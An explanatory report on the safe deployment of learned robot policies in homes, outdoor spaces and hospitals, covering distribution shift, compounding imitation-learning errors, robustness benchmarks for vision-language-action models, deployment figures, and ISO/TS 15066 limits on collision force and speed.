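# Safe deployment of learned robot policies in homes, outdoor spaces and healthcare

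## Learned robot policies and the places where they now work

A robot policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. For most of the history of robotics, engineers wrote this program by hand, and the robots that ran it worked behind fences in factories. A learned policy is a neural network trained on examples or through practice. Training sets its weights, the millions or billions of internal numbers that determine how the robot moves. Companies are now putting learned policies into robots for kitchens, pavements and hospital corridors. Safe deployment means getting useful work from these robots without injuring people or damaging property, including in situations that the training did not cover.

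### The control loop

Nearly every robot runs a loop in which sensors measure the robot and its surroundings, the policy computes an action, and the motors carry it out. At time $t$, the policy $\pi$ takes an observation $o_t$ and returns an action $a_t = \pi(o_t)$. For a household robot, the observation includes camera images, joint angles and perhaps fingertip pressure. The action is usually a list of target angles, one for each joint.

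The motor controller runs a faster loop beneath the policy, comparing each joint's target angle with its measured angle and correcting the motor, commonly about 1,000 times a second. It receives no camera images, so it will drive an arm into a cupboard door if the targets lead there.

A programmed robot follows rules that a person wrote. For example, a welding arm moves to point A, closes its gripper, moves to point B and starts the weld. If a sensor finds no part at A, the arm waits. An engineer can read that program and work out which movements it can produce, but nobody can yet do this with a learned policy. No single weight in the network stands for "keep the cup upright", and developers find out what the network does in a given situation mostly by trying it. Many robots combine the two kinds of control, such as a learned controller for the legs and a programmed one for the gripper.

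### How a policy learns

In imitation learning, a person performs the task through the robot, often by steering it remotely (teleoperation), while a computer records each observation $o_i$ together with the action $a_i$ that the person chose. Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the network's outputs match the person's, for example by shrinking the sum

$$\sum_i \lVert \pi_\theta(o_i) - a_i \rVert^2 .$$

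Researchers call this simplest form behavioural cloning. The sum covers only recorded situations, so it does not directly constrain what the network outputs in other situations.

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns from a score instead of from demonstrations. It tries movements, a reward function scores the results, and training makes high-scoring movements more likely. Developers use this method mainly for walking and balance, and they train mainly in simulation because a policy falls thousands of times while learning to walk. No simulator reproduces friction, mass and motor delay exactly, so developers vary them at random from run to run (domain randomisation), hoping that the real robot will behave within the range covered in training.

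Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, trained its walking controller this way. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the company ran more than 200,000 simulated environments in parallel. Even at real-time speed, one hour of this gives almost 23 years of practice. The network learned to track over 1,000 hours of recorded human motion, so the method also uses imitation. The trained network has 10 million weights and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

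A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot movements, so one network can perform many tasks, whereas a policy trained only to fold towels can do nothing else. Developers usually take a model already trained on web text and images and train it further on robot demonstrations. Figure's first VLA, introduced in *Helix*, matched the speed of policies trained to imitate demonstrations of a single task and, by the company's account, handled thousands of objects that were new to it.

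Larger networks take longer to run, so designers stack networks that run at different rates. In Helix 02, a slow upper layer interprets the scene and the instruction and passes a goal to the middle layer. The middle layer turns camera, touch and joint readings into joint targets 200 times a second, and the lowest layer, a walking controller, issues motor commands 1,000 times a second. A hand moving at one metre per second travels 5 millimetres between outputs of the middle layer and 1 millimetre between outputs of the lowest.

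Many other VLAs run only a few times a second, too slowly for smooth motion. Their developers therefore use action chunks, short sequences of movements that the policy outputs all at once and the robot carries out before the policy processes new images. At 50 movements a second, a chunk of 50 lasts one second, so a robot that carries out the whole chunk is, by the end, acting on images more than a second old. Developers can cut chunks short and recompute sooner, but this takes more computing and sometimes causes a jerk where two chunks meet. The motor controller runs at its full rate throughout, but it only holds the joints to the targets in the chunk.

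### What kept factory robots safe

About five million industrial robots were at work in 2025, and factories installed more than 600,000 new ones that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Most of these machines could kill a person. Workers' safety depends largely on the arrangement around the robot and very little on how sophisticated its program is.

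The first part of the arrangement is to keep people away from the moving robot. A fence surrounds the robot, and opening the gate stops it. Where people must reach in, a light curtain can replace the gate, and engineers calculate how far from the robot to put it. If a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second and the robot takes half a second to stop, the person covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the curtain must be at least that far away.

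The task is also fixed. The same part arrives in the same place and the arm repeats the same path, so a week of trials covers nearly everything the robot will encounter. Finally, the cell has a rated stop, which is a stop function with sensors, wiring and brakes designed to a stated, very low probability of failure. It works independently of the robot's main program, so it still works if the program is wrong.

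Learned policies have so far entered factories largely on these terms. BMW ran one of Figure's earlier humanoids for ten months at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where the robot placed sheet-metal parts for welding. It moved more than 90,000 parts in roughly 1,250 hours, about one every 50 seconds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) notes that BMW also put up additional safety barriers and partitions. The pilot is good evidence that a humanoid can keep up with a production line, but much weaker evidence that it can safely share a room with people.

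### What changes outside the factory

Engineers call homes, streets and wards "unstructured". The word is vague until one says what varies:

- objects: mugs, toys, pill boxes and cables, in shapes and materials that the training data may lack;
- people: children, visitors, patients and passers-by, none of whom has had safety training;
- layout: furniture moves, doors open and close, and no two buildings match;
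- surfaces: wet tiles, rugs, kerbs, gravel;
- tasks: whatever the owner happens to ask for.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), which presents a VLA for household work, treats the first and third of these as the central difficulty of robotics, harder than dexterity. A robot has to do even a simple task correctly among new objects in a new place. The last item separates a "generalist robot", as Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) use the term in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, from a machine with one job. Such a robot takes an open-ended instruction along with its sensor readings. Their running example is a home robot that cooks, cleans and does repairs.

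A robot in a home works among the family, so it can't be fenced off, and its task isn't fixed either. There are some substitutes for these safeguards. 1X, which makes the NEO humanoid for private homes, lets owners mark "no-go" zones, according to The Robot Report, and has kept the robot light and soft, without gaps that could pinch a finger. These measures make some collisions less likely and reduce the force of others.

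A pavement delivery robot has a narrow task, driving from a shop to a door, but its operator cannot control who or what crosses its path. Although hospitals can plan routes and instruct staff, their corridors still fill with beds, visitors and frail people. A robot that lifts or washes patients cannot be kept apart from them because it has to touch them.

Robots in homes, outdoor spaces and healthcare still have at least the hardware for a safety-rated stop. Stopping makes a robot harmless in an empty cell, but it may not do so on a staircase or at a road crossing.

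### Homes: many orders, few deliveries

Simple robots, such as vacuums with one task and little strength, have been common in homes for years. The International Federation of Robotics put sales of consumer robots at close to 20 million in 2024, most of them for domestic jobs such as cleaning floors and mowing lawns. Humanoids are still scarce. About 7,000 full-size ones, taller than 140 centimetres, were sold worldwide in 2025, according to the federation's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), which covers commercial and professional uses and adds that current applications often need a person to control the robot remotely.

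Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, gives a larger estimate of about 20,000 humanoids installed in 2025. He puts the number working only in the low thousands and says most of the rest were bought for entertainment. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) presents that estimate alongside the accounts of Agility Robotics, a maker of warehouse humanoids that listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Orders in this industry are poor evidence that robots are working. Agility had a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, all from one related party and due to ship in 2027, but its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $174,362.

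1X's humanoid NEO is the home robot to watch. 1X takes pre-orders at $20,000 and promised to ship the first robots to homes in 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* reports that 1X's California factory aims to build 10,000 robots in its first year, and that 1X said buyers had claimed all of that capacity within five days of pre-orders opening in October 2025. Production has begun, and heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* puts the first private deliveries at the end of the year. On 3 November, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called NEO "upcoming", so household use at any scale was only a plan at that point.

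It is also unclear how much of the work NEO's learned policy will do. 1X promises that the robot will open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off lights from the first day. For chores NEO has not learned, the owner can book a 1X employee to operate it remotely, which also trains the robot. 1X had not specified which functions would run without a person, according to OODA Loop's *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*. A Wall Street Journal reporter who tried NEO around the time pre-orders opened found it slow and error-prone and saw it do nothing autonomously, according to a summary in Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for Neo Home Robot*.

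That test is more than a year old, and 1X claims that its "world model" lets NEO cope with the changing light and clutter of a home. But when the company demonstrated NEO's new hands in July 2026, engineers had programmed some of the movements in advance or were controlling them live, according to a WIRED interview relayed in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026). Viewers therefore cannot tell whether a video of a robot changing a light bulb shows a learned policy, a script or a person with a controller.

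In September 2026, Figure tested its robots on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes where they had not trained. The robots finished the whole task in 56% of trials. A version without pretraining on Figure's dataset of human behaviour did so in 9%, as Salvador reported, so generalisation to new homes is improving quickly. Still, 44% of trials failed, and the completion rate does not distinguish harmless failures, such as a towel left unfolded, from damaging ones, such as a lamp knocked over. For safety, that difference matters more than the rate. The results also come from company trials rather than from robots sold to customers. Tesla has postponed customer deliveries of its Optimus humanoid to late 2027 because of problems with its hands, durability and AI, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*.

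### Pavements and hospitals: fleets with narrow jobs

Many robots now work outdoors. Serve Robotics (2026), an American company whose robots carry meals and groceries along pavements, counted 2,000 deployed robots in 20 cities at the end of 2025. Far fewer make deliveries on a given day. The average was 792 in the second quarter of 2026, down from 812 the quarter before, and both numbers include the company's indoor robots. Together, those 792 were available for 9,809 hours a day, a little over 12 hours each. Serve Robotics also cut its revenue forecast for the year because orders through Uber Eats had fallen short. The company calls the fleet autonomous, but its results do not show how much of the driving a neural network does and how much conventional planning software does.

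Serve acquired its indoor robots in 2026 when it bought Diligent Robotics, whose machines work in hospitals. In the first half of that year, Serve added two hospitals and extended seven contracts with existing hospital customers. It does not publish a separate count of its hospital robots.

Sales of "medical robots" are far higher, at around 16,700 in 2024, but they are weak evidence of how widely learned policies are used. The category includes surgical robots, which a surgeon normally steers throughout, as well as machines for rehabilitation and laboratory analysis. A 2025 review of 41 studies of care robots, published in *Geriatric Nursing*, found benefits for depression and quality of life in older people, along with concerns about usability and safety. Salvador rightly adds that these findings come from many types of robot and do not show that the humanoids now offered for homes can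 safely give personal care.

### A mug of tea

Buyers of home robots want them to run errands such as fetching tea. Suppose someone on the sofa says "bring me the tea", without mentioning that the tea is hot or that a three-year-old is playing on the living-room floor. A robot with a VLA picks up a full mug in the kitchen and carries it past the child. The robot moves at half a metre per second and its action chunks last one second, so it travels half a metre between observations. No fence separates it from the child, who may stand up or reach for the mug at any moment. An emergency stop would halt the robot's joints, but the hot tea could still spill.

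## How an unfamiliar situation turns into an unsafe movement

A home robot's policy is trained on recordings of particular kitchens, mugs and people. Distribution shift is any difference between the situations in those recordings and the ones the robot meets in use. Observations in training come from a distribution $P_{\text{train}}(o)$, while observations in the home come from a different one, $P_{\text{use}}(o)$. A single situation is out-of-distribution (OOD) if the training data contain nothing sufficiently similar. There is no agreed measure of "sufficiently similar", which is a particular problem for models trained on internet data.

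A rare event can still be within the training distribution. If three of 100,000 recordings show a mug with a broken handle, the data cover that case, but three examples among so many have little effect on the policy's weights. A policy can also be wrong about a familiar situation. Ahmed and Begum (2026) note in *TAIL-Safe* that imitation policies often fail inside their training distribution because they are extremely sensitive to the starting position and because small approximation errors add up.

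Shifts come in several types, which call for different things from the robot:

- New appearance: the same mug in evening light, or through a smeared lens. The right movement stays the same.
- New object: a travel cup without a handle, which needs another grip.
- Familiar objects in a new combination: the data contain mugs and toy railways, but nobody ever carried a mug across a railway.
- Changed physics: a fuller mug, a freshly waxed floor or a worn gear. The camera image may look perfectly ordinary.
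- Unexpected human behaviour: a child runs up and grabs the robot's arm. People also react to the robot, so this shift depends partly on what the robot does.

*REALM*, a benchmark for robot arms (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025), sorts changes into visual, semantic and behavioural ones. A behavioural change alters the movement that the task requires, whereas a purely visual change alters only the image. For safety, whether the required movement changes is a better criterion than how strange the image looks.

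Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested OpenVLA, an open VLA, on simulated tasks. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut its successes from 57 to 17 in 100 episodes. When the colours were rescaled, no failures were recorded. That result is weak evidence because it is hard to reconcile with the 43 failures on clean images. Even without it, the tests show that an unusual image doesn't always lead to failure and that the policy can also fail on ordinary images.

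### Small errors that grow

Suppose a robot's gripper closes five millimetres too low on a mug's handle and the mug tips by a few degrees. The people who recorded the demonstrations held their mugs level, so the network has no training data for a tilted one. Its next action may level the mug, or may tip it further, into a state even less like the recordings. A nudge from a passer-by or a safety filter that overrides an action can start the same sequence. Software that labels photographs doesn't have this problem, because a wrong label doesn't affect the next photograph.

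Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell put a limit on the damage in a result that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate. Let a task last $T$ steps, let each step cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible), and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the human expert $\pi^*$, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then

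$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon .$$

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) bounds the expected loss by assuming that the policy never recovers from its first error. That error comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and the policy then incurs the maximum loss at each of the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. Summed over all $t$, the expected loss is at most $T^2\varepsilon$, and never more than $T$.

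If a policy takes one wrong action in a thousand ($\varepsilon = 0.001$) and runs for 50 seconds at ten actions a second ($T = 500$), the bound allows an extra cost of $500^2 \times 0.001 = 250$, half of the maximum. This is a worst case. Summing the terms exactly gives about 107, because 61% of runs contain no error. Real policies also often recover after an error, which can lower the extra cost further. But Ross and colleagues point out that on some tasks the extra cost does grow with the square of $T$, so doubling the length of such a task can quadruple the extra cost.

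Their remedy is a training procedure called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The robot runs its own policy, the expert states the right action for each state that the robot reached, and the developers add these corrections to the data and train again. If the policy's error rate on its own states is $\varepsilon$, the bound becomes

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon ,$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With $u = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$ again, the extra cost is at most 0.5 instead of 250. The comparison flatters DAgger a little, since a network may find it harder to reach the same $\varepsilon$ on the more varied states that it gets itself into.

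The advantage of correcting the robot on its own states over plain imitation depends mostly on $u$. If an expert could level the mug within a step or two, $u$ is small. If the tea has already landed on the child, no later action can undo that. In the worst case, $u$ is as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm avoids the quadratic growth, even one that can consult the expert during training. Correcting the robot on its own states therefore works well for reversible mistakes, but safety largely concerns irreversible ones.

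The procedure also requires the robot to make its mistakes during training. Ross and colleagues tried it on two video games, a kart race and Super Mario, where crashes do no harm. Sinha and colleagues observe that recording dangerous situations with real robots may itself endanger people. Developers mostly collect and release recordings of successes.

Both bounds treat an action as either right or wrong, but a joint target is a real number that never exactly matches the expert's. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in control problems that look benign. For example, a 1-millimetre deviation that grows by 5% a step reaches 13 centimetres after 100 steps. If the system may be unstable, like a body balancing on two legs, learning from recorded demonstrations alone cannot rule out exponential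 growth. The paper also shows that, for better-behaved systems, even plain behavioural cloning avoids the problem if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the ideal path.

A policy trained on broad data sometimes recovers from errors in ways that nobody planned. *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, a student's account of entering a Stanford contest in simulated housework, describes a policy that was trained on 22 tasks and began to back away from failed grasps and try again, although no demonstration had shown this. The robot still scored only 1.78% in the contest, so the recoveries were far from enough.

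### Old images and shortcuts

A policy can correct an error only after it has processed a new image. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents a VLA from Physical Intelligence that outputs chunks of 50 steps, of which the robot carries out 15 or 25. On most of the robots used, that takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. Training also prepares the policy for delays of up to 0.24 seconds while it computes the next chunk. A robot carrying a mug at half a metre per second could therefore travel up to 37 centimetres while acting on one set of images.

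*What Training Robot Policies Taught Me* describes a contest in which recomputing actions more often lowered a robot's success rate. When the policy recomputed at every step and averaged its overlapping predictions, the robot succeeded in roughly 30% of navigation tasks. When the robot carried out 50 actions over about two seconds without using new images, it succeeded in all of them. The policy had no memory, so halfway through a doorway it could output the movements for opening the door again and cause a collision. New images help less if the policy has no information about what the robot was just doing.

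The same robot's policy also learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the demonstrator's actions in the training data without being the reason for them. People move smoothly, so predicting that the current motion will continue is usually accurate. The network relied on joint positions to make this prediction, and its error on recordings held back from training was low. In use, the robot jittered in place because the policy had never learned to start a movement. The team had to see this failure before they knew what to change, and they fixed it by hiding the joint positions during much of the training.

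With another shortcut, the instruction has almost no influence on the robot's movement. If a scene in the training data always goes with the same task, the policy can predict the movement from the image alone. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a VLA called OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions, and on one of four groups of tasks it did about as well as before. When they replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce" in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to go for the original object. A person who tells such a robot "not that mug" may therefore be unable to redirect its arm.

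This weakness is shrinking. Ai and colleagues told π0.7 to put rubbish in the dish bin and dishes in the rubbish bin, the reverse of what its training recordings showed. It followed the instruction much more reliably than the company's earlier models.

Finally, a standard policy has no built-in way to signal that it doesn't know what to do. It returns a full set of joint targets for a black image just as it does for a clear one. Mahato and Ren tried to detect failures by shifting the camera image slightly several times and measuring how much OpenVLA's actions varied. This method scored 0.496 at predicting failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Other signals do better, but designers have to add failure detection themselves.

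### What small changes do to current policies

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm, and good VLAs now complete nearly all of them. Fei and colleagues tested ten models on these tasks, changing one thing at a time, in seven categories. Without changes, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of runs and π0, a predecessor of π0.7, in 94.2%. The table shows the success rate (%) after each change. The last column comes from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), whose method, MCF-Proto, expresses movements relative to the scene in front of the robot instead of in fixed room coordinates.

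| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | MCF-Proto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 15.8 | 59.7 | 69.7 |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.6 | 37.2 | 66.0 |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0 | 81.5 | 80.1 |
| Lighting | 79.6 | 85.8 | 98.3 |
| Background | 78.5 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
| Image noise | 79.4 | 76.7 | 84.0 |
| Object layout | 70.4 | 77.1 | 82.1 |

Changes of geometry lower scores the most, which fits the mechanism above. A different starting pose immediately puts the arm in states that no demonstrator visited, whereas a new tablecloth doesn't change the correct movement. Within the layout category, several models coped well with extra objects but failed when the target was moved, apparently because they had learned its usual position. A camera on the robot's wrist, which sees the object up close, explains the good scores for lighting better than general visual skill does. Models without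 one often lost more than 50 points when the light changed.

The newer column shows real progress within about seven months, most of all for the starting pose. One robot in three still fails there.

In November 2026, Chen, Li and colleagues ran a broader test of seven VLAs, reported in *LIBERO-MOR*. They applied 22 disturbances at three strengths to 40 tasks, with five random starts each. Including undisturbed runs, this made 13,400 runs per model and 93,800 in total. The models succeeded in 79–97% of runs without disturbances and 40–63% with them. Blocking part of the camera's view was the most harmful, reducing success to an average of 33% of a model's normal rate. Success fell to 39% of normal with errors in the gripper's reported position, 48% with delayed commands and 78% with an irrelevant extra object.

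Averages can hide sudden collapses in performance. π0.5 kept 67% of its normal success rate under mild motion blur, 36% under medium blur and 0.5% under strong blur. Another model, TBD-VLA, stayed near 68% at all three levels. A developer who tested only mild blur would have found the two about equally robust. Chen and colleagues applied only one disturbance at a time, whereas moving a robot to another house changes the light, the furniture and the camera's view at once.

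To test whether failures in a simulator reflect failures on real robots, Sedlacek and colleagues paired almost 800 real runs with simulated copies, using three VLAs, seven tasks and five kinds of change. The robot's progress on a task in simulation correlated strongly with its progress in reality. They found generalisation to be an open problem for all three models, which date from 2024 and 2025.

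Performance drops even more for humanoids that must walk as well as handle objects. In *LocoManiLab* (2026), a testbed for such robots, the policy that performed best in new scenes succeeded in 15.5% of trials there, compared with 77.9% on tasks from its training.

These success rates also do not separate harmless failures from harmful ones, and the disturbances in LIBERO-Plus, LIBERO-MOR and REALM do not include a person moving through the scene. These benchmarks therefore provide the least evidence about unexpected human behaviour, the shift that matters most when a child is near hot tea.

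### Does more data remove the problem?

Many developers expect these gaps to close as training data grow, and results from 2026 give them good reason. Pretraining on recordings of human behaviour raised the success rate of Figure's robots in unfamiliar homes from 9% to 56%. 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) reports 237 successes in 420 blind-scored trials, and says that performance rose predictably with the amount of pretraining. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* describes strict scoring: the robots had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to tidy a living room, and a single safety intervention by a person made a trial a failure. However, the robots had already learned the three chores elsewhere, so the test shows that they can do known chores in new homes with new objects, but not that they can do new chores.

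π0.7 goes further in that direction. Ai and colleagues tested it in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data, with sequences of three to six instructions, and it clearly beat its predecessors. Success was often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. They also trained versions with a fifth of the data removed. Removing the most varied fifth did clearly more harm to performance on new tasks than removing a random fifth. Sinha and colleagues likewise argue that coverage matters more than volume, and that it has to include failures and dangerous events.

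Rare events are where this approach runs into trouble. Suppose that some situation, say a child pulling on the robot's arm while it pours, arises once in a million errands, so $p = 10^{-6}$. The chance that $N$ recorded errands contain no example is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-Np},$$

which for 100,000 recordings is 90%. Now put 10,000 robots into homes, the number that 1X's factory aims to build in its first year, and let each run 50 errands a day. The fleet completes 500,000 errands a day and meets the situation every other day, or about 180 times a year.

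Ten million recordings would almost certainly include it, but they would still have a 90% chance of missing any given situation that is a hundred times rarer. If homes hold a thousand different situations that rare, the fleet meets one of them five times a day. With more data, the situations still missing from the recordings are rarer, but the total risk falls only if the number of possible situations does not grow too fast as they get rarer. Success rates on everyday chores provide almost no information about how fast that number grows.

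Developers also cannot test every combination of conditions before release. Ten factors such as table height, camera angle and instruction wording, with five values each, make almost ten million combinations. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), a large study for real-robot testing, uses a little over 700 trials for each of three tasks. Its method chooses the most informative conditions to test next, which makes better use of the trials but still covers only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

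An encounter need not cause harm, because a policy may handle a situation it has never met. If it does so 99 times in 100, the 180 encounters would lead to about two failures a year, and many failures are harmless. A company that recorded everything its fleet did would also have about 180 examples after a year, though the first of them would occur in customers' homes.

Recordings of people could supply examples of rare events earlier. Figure's collection grows by about 35 minutes of human experience every second, according to 腾讯科技, or some 50,000 hours a day. It must contain a great many household mishaps, but they happen to human bodies, so the recordings cannot show the states that a robot's own errors lead to, which is where errors start to compound.

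### What is unfamiliar to a model trained on the internet?

The developers of a VLA can't list everything in the web data used to train it, so it is fair to object that nobody can say which situations are OOD for it. Ai and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty even with their own data. They collected no recordings of a robot loading an air fryer, but their dataset may contain related movements under another label or as part of another task, so they can't say for certain which tasks are new.

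*On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple, strengthens the objection to calling a situation unfamiliar whenever it is missing from the robot demonstrations. In the study, a general AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, controlled a robot arm directly by receiving camera images, writing short programs to move the arm and then checking the result. It was given no demonstrations, so all 108 real trials would count as OOD by that test, yet it succeeded in 104. Two policies built specially for robots, FLUX 3 Action and π0.5, succeeded in 49 and 30 respectively.

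Most of its difficulties were collisions with the table, the walls of a bin or the robot's own body, because the motion planning relied on imperfect camera calibration and left out parts such as cables. The arm's protective reflex then interrupted the motion. When trials ended at that point, without letting the model recover, successes fell to 94. Training on web data had evidently prepared the model much better to understand the tasks than to account for the exact shape of this arm. The model was also slow. Successful trials took 280 seconds on average, including 211 seconds of reasoning. Unlike cubes on a table, a child will not stay still while the model reasons.

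Coverage is therefore better judged separately for each thing that a movement depends on. A model may have been trained on millions of pictures of mugs but no records of how this gripper slips on a wet handle. Another approach is to set aside the training data and ask where the measured failure rates hold. If a robot fails in 1% of errands by day and 10% at dusk, the daytime rate is no guide to its safety at dusk, even if its training data included many photographs of dusk. Under this approach, being out of distribution (OOD) is a matter of degree, relative to a task and a set of tests. This doesn't require a list of the training data, but someone must have measured the failure rate, and no one has done so for the rarest situations.

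## What makes a robot's movement harmful

Safety engineers distinguish harm, hazard and risk. Harm is injury to a person or damage to property. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a swinging arm or a mug of hot tea. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A robot that swings its arm at head height once in 10,000 errands may therefore be far more dangerous than one that misses a mug's handle in one attempt out of ten, because closing a gripper on air poses almost no risk.

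A wrong movement causes harm when the robot presses too hard on a person's body, concentrates its force on too small an area, delivers too much energy at once, or brings something dangerous, such as a blade or boiling water, into contact with the person. Energy also causes the injury when someone jumps back from a robot and falls, but it comes from the fall itself.

*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) catalogues 126 hazardous events involving humanoids, drawn from research papers, company reports and online videos. The robot fell onto a person in 18 of them, struck someone with its arm or torso in 15, and dropped an object in 11. In 9, the danger came from a tool. Many of the events are not confirmed injuries, and the catalogue can't show how often such events happen because it doesn't cover a known number of working hours.

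### How hard may a robot hit someone?

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, requires designers of factory robots that work beside people to either prevent collisions or keep force and pressure below a limit for each part of the body (*Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, 2021). The 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2 adopted these limits unchanged (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, 2026). That standard covers industrial robots (The Robot Report, *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul*, 2025), so the limits can serve only as a reference for home robots.

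The limits on contact force depend on how long the contact lasts. If a robot's arm pins someone against a wall, the force continues and the person can't move away. For this kind of clamping, the limit at the chest is 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms. The limit is twice as high for an impact lasting less than half a second, because tissue tolerates short loads better.

To turn a force limit into a speed limit, engineers model the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The first mass, $m_R$, is the robot's effective mass: how heavy the robot is at the point of contact, in the direction of the blow. The second, $m_H$, is the effective mass of the body part, and the spring, with stiffness $k$, represents the tissue. The spring is most compressed at the moment when both masses move at the same speed. Conservation of momentum then determines how much of the robot's energy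 has gone into the tissue, and a spring pushing back with force $F$ stores $F^2/2k$, so

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k}, \qquad \mu = \left(\frac{1}{m_R}+\frac{1}{m_H}\right)^{-1}.$$

Solving for the speed gives the limit $v = F/\sqrt{\mu k}$.

Suppose an arm with an effective mass of 5 kg strikes someone's chest. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, list the specification's values for the chest as a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and a mass of 40 kg. The combined mass $\mu$ is then 4.44 kg, and with a force limit of 280 newtons

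$$v = \frac{280}{\sqrt{4.44 \times 25{,}000}} \approx 0.84 \text{ m/s}.$$

That is slower than walking pace. At this speed the chest absorbs about 1.6 joules.

In this model, the force peaks about 21 milliseconds after first contact. A VLA that runs a few times a second will usually not have produced a new action by then. Some robots stop when a change in motor current reveals a collision, but *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) notes that this is also too slow to reduce the first peak much. To limit that peak, the arm must therefore already be moving slowly when it makes contact.

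The table applies the formula to other body parts, again with a robot mass of 5 kg. The "free" column assumes the body part can recoil and uses twice the sustained limit. The "clamped" column assumes the body part can't move and uses the sustained limit.

| Body part | Sustained limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Mass (kg) | Free (m/s) | Clamped (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 140 | 25 | 40 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
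| Abdomen | 110 | 10 | 40 | 1.04 | 0.49 |
| Lower arm | 160 | 40 | 2 | 1.34 | 0.36 |
| Hand | 140 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.40 | 0.23 |

A robot's permissible speed near a hand trapped against a worktop is a sixth of its speed near a free hand, because a free hand is light enough to be knocked out of the way and a trapped one can't recoil. The face has the lowest force limit, 65 newtons sustained, which gives a permissible speed of only 0.16 m/s even when the head is free to move.

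Engineers interpret the specification differently. If a person is standing with their back to a wall, one engineer might apply the brief-impact limit to the first blow and allow 0.79 m/s at the chest, while another might apply the sustained limit and allow 0.40 m/s. The paper *ISO/TS 15066* (2022) compares several such interpretations, which lead to different risk assessments. The robot's effective mass is also uncertain. The specification estimates it as half the mass of the moving parts plus the load. Zanella and colleagues report that this estimate is often too cautious, but in some arm positions it is too low and therefore permits too much speed.

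### Whose bodies do the limits describe?

The force limits come largely from a study at the University of Mainz in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. Pain generally starts at forces well below those that cause injury, so the limits are cautious for people like those volunteers. The specification has no separate values for children, frail older people or patients.

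Putting a child's weight into the formula doesn't solve this. Lowering $m_H$ from 40 kg to 15 kg, the whole weight of a small child, *raises* the permissible speed at the chest from 0.84 to 0.91 m/s, because a lighter body recoils more easily. But the calculation still uses an adult's pain limit and stiffness, and the recoil may knock the child over.

Crash tests give more direct evidence. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) drove a wheeled robot into dummies at 1.0, 1.5 and 3.1 m/s. The robot weighed 60 kg alone and 133 kg with a dummy passenger, and the child dummy weighed 15 kg. At 3.1 m/s, the estimated probability of a serious chest injury to the child was 32% without the passenger and 51% with the passenger. A blow to the head from the robot with its passenger carried a 14% risk of serious injury. At 1.5 m/s and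 below, impacts to the child's head or chest posed no significant risk of serious injury.

The adult's lower legs were more vulnerable. The risk of a broken shin was about 8% even at 1.0 m/s and 33% at 3.1 m/s. The dummy represented an average man, and Paez-Granados and Billard estimated that the fracture risk is 1.7 to 1.9 times as high for people over 70.

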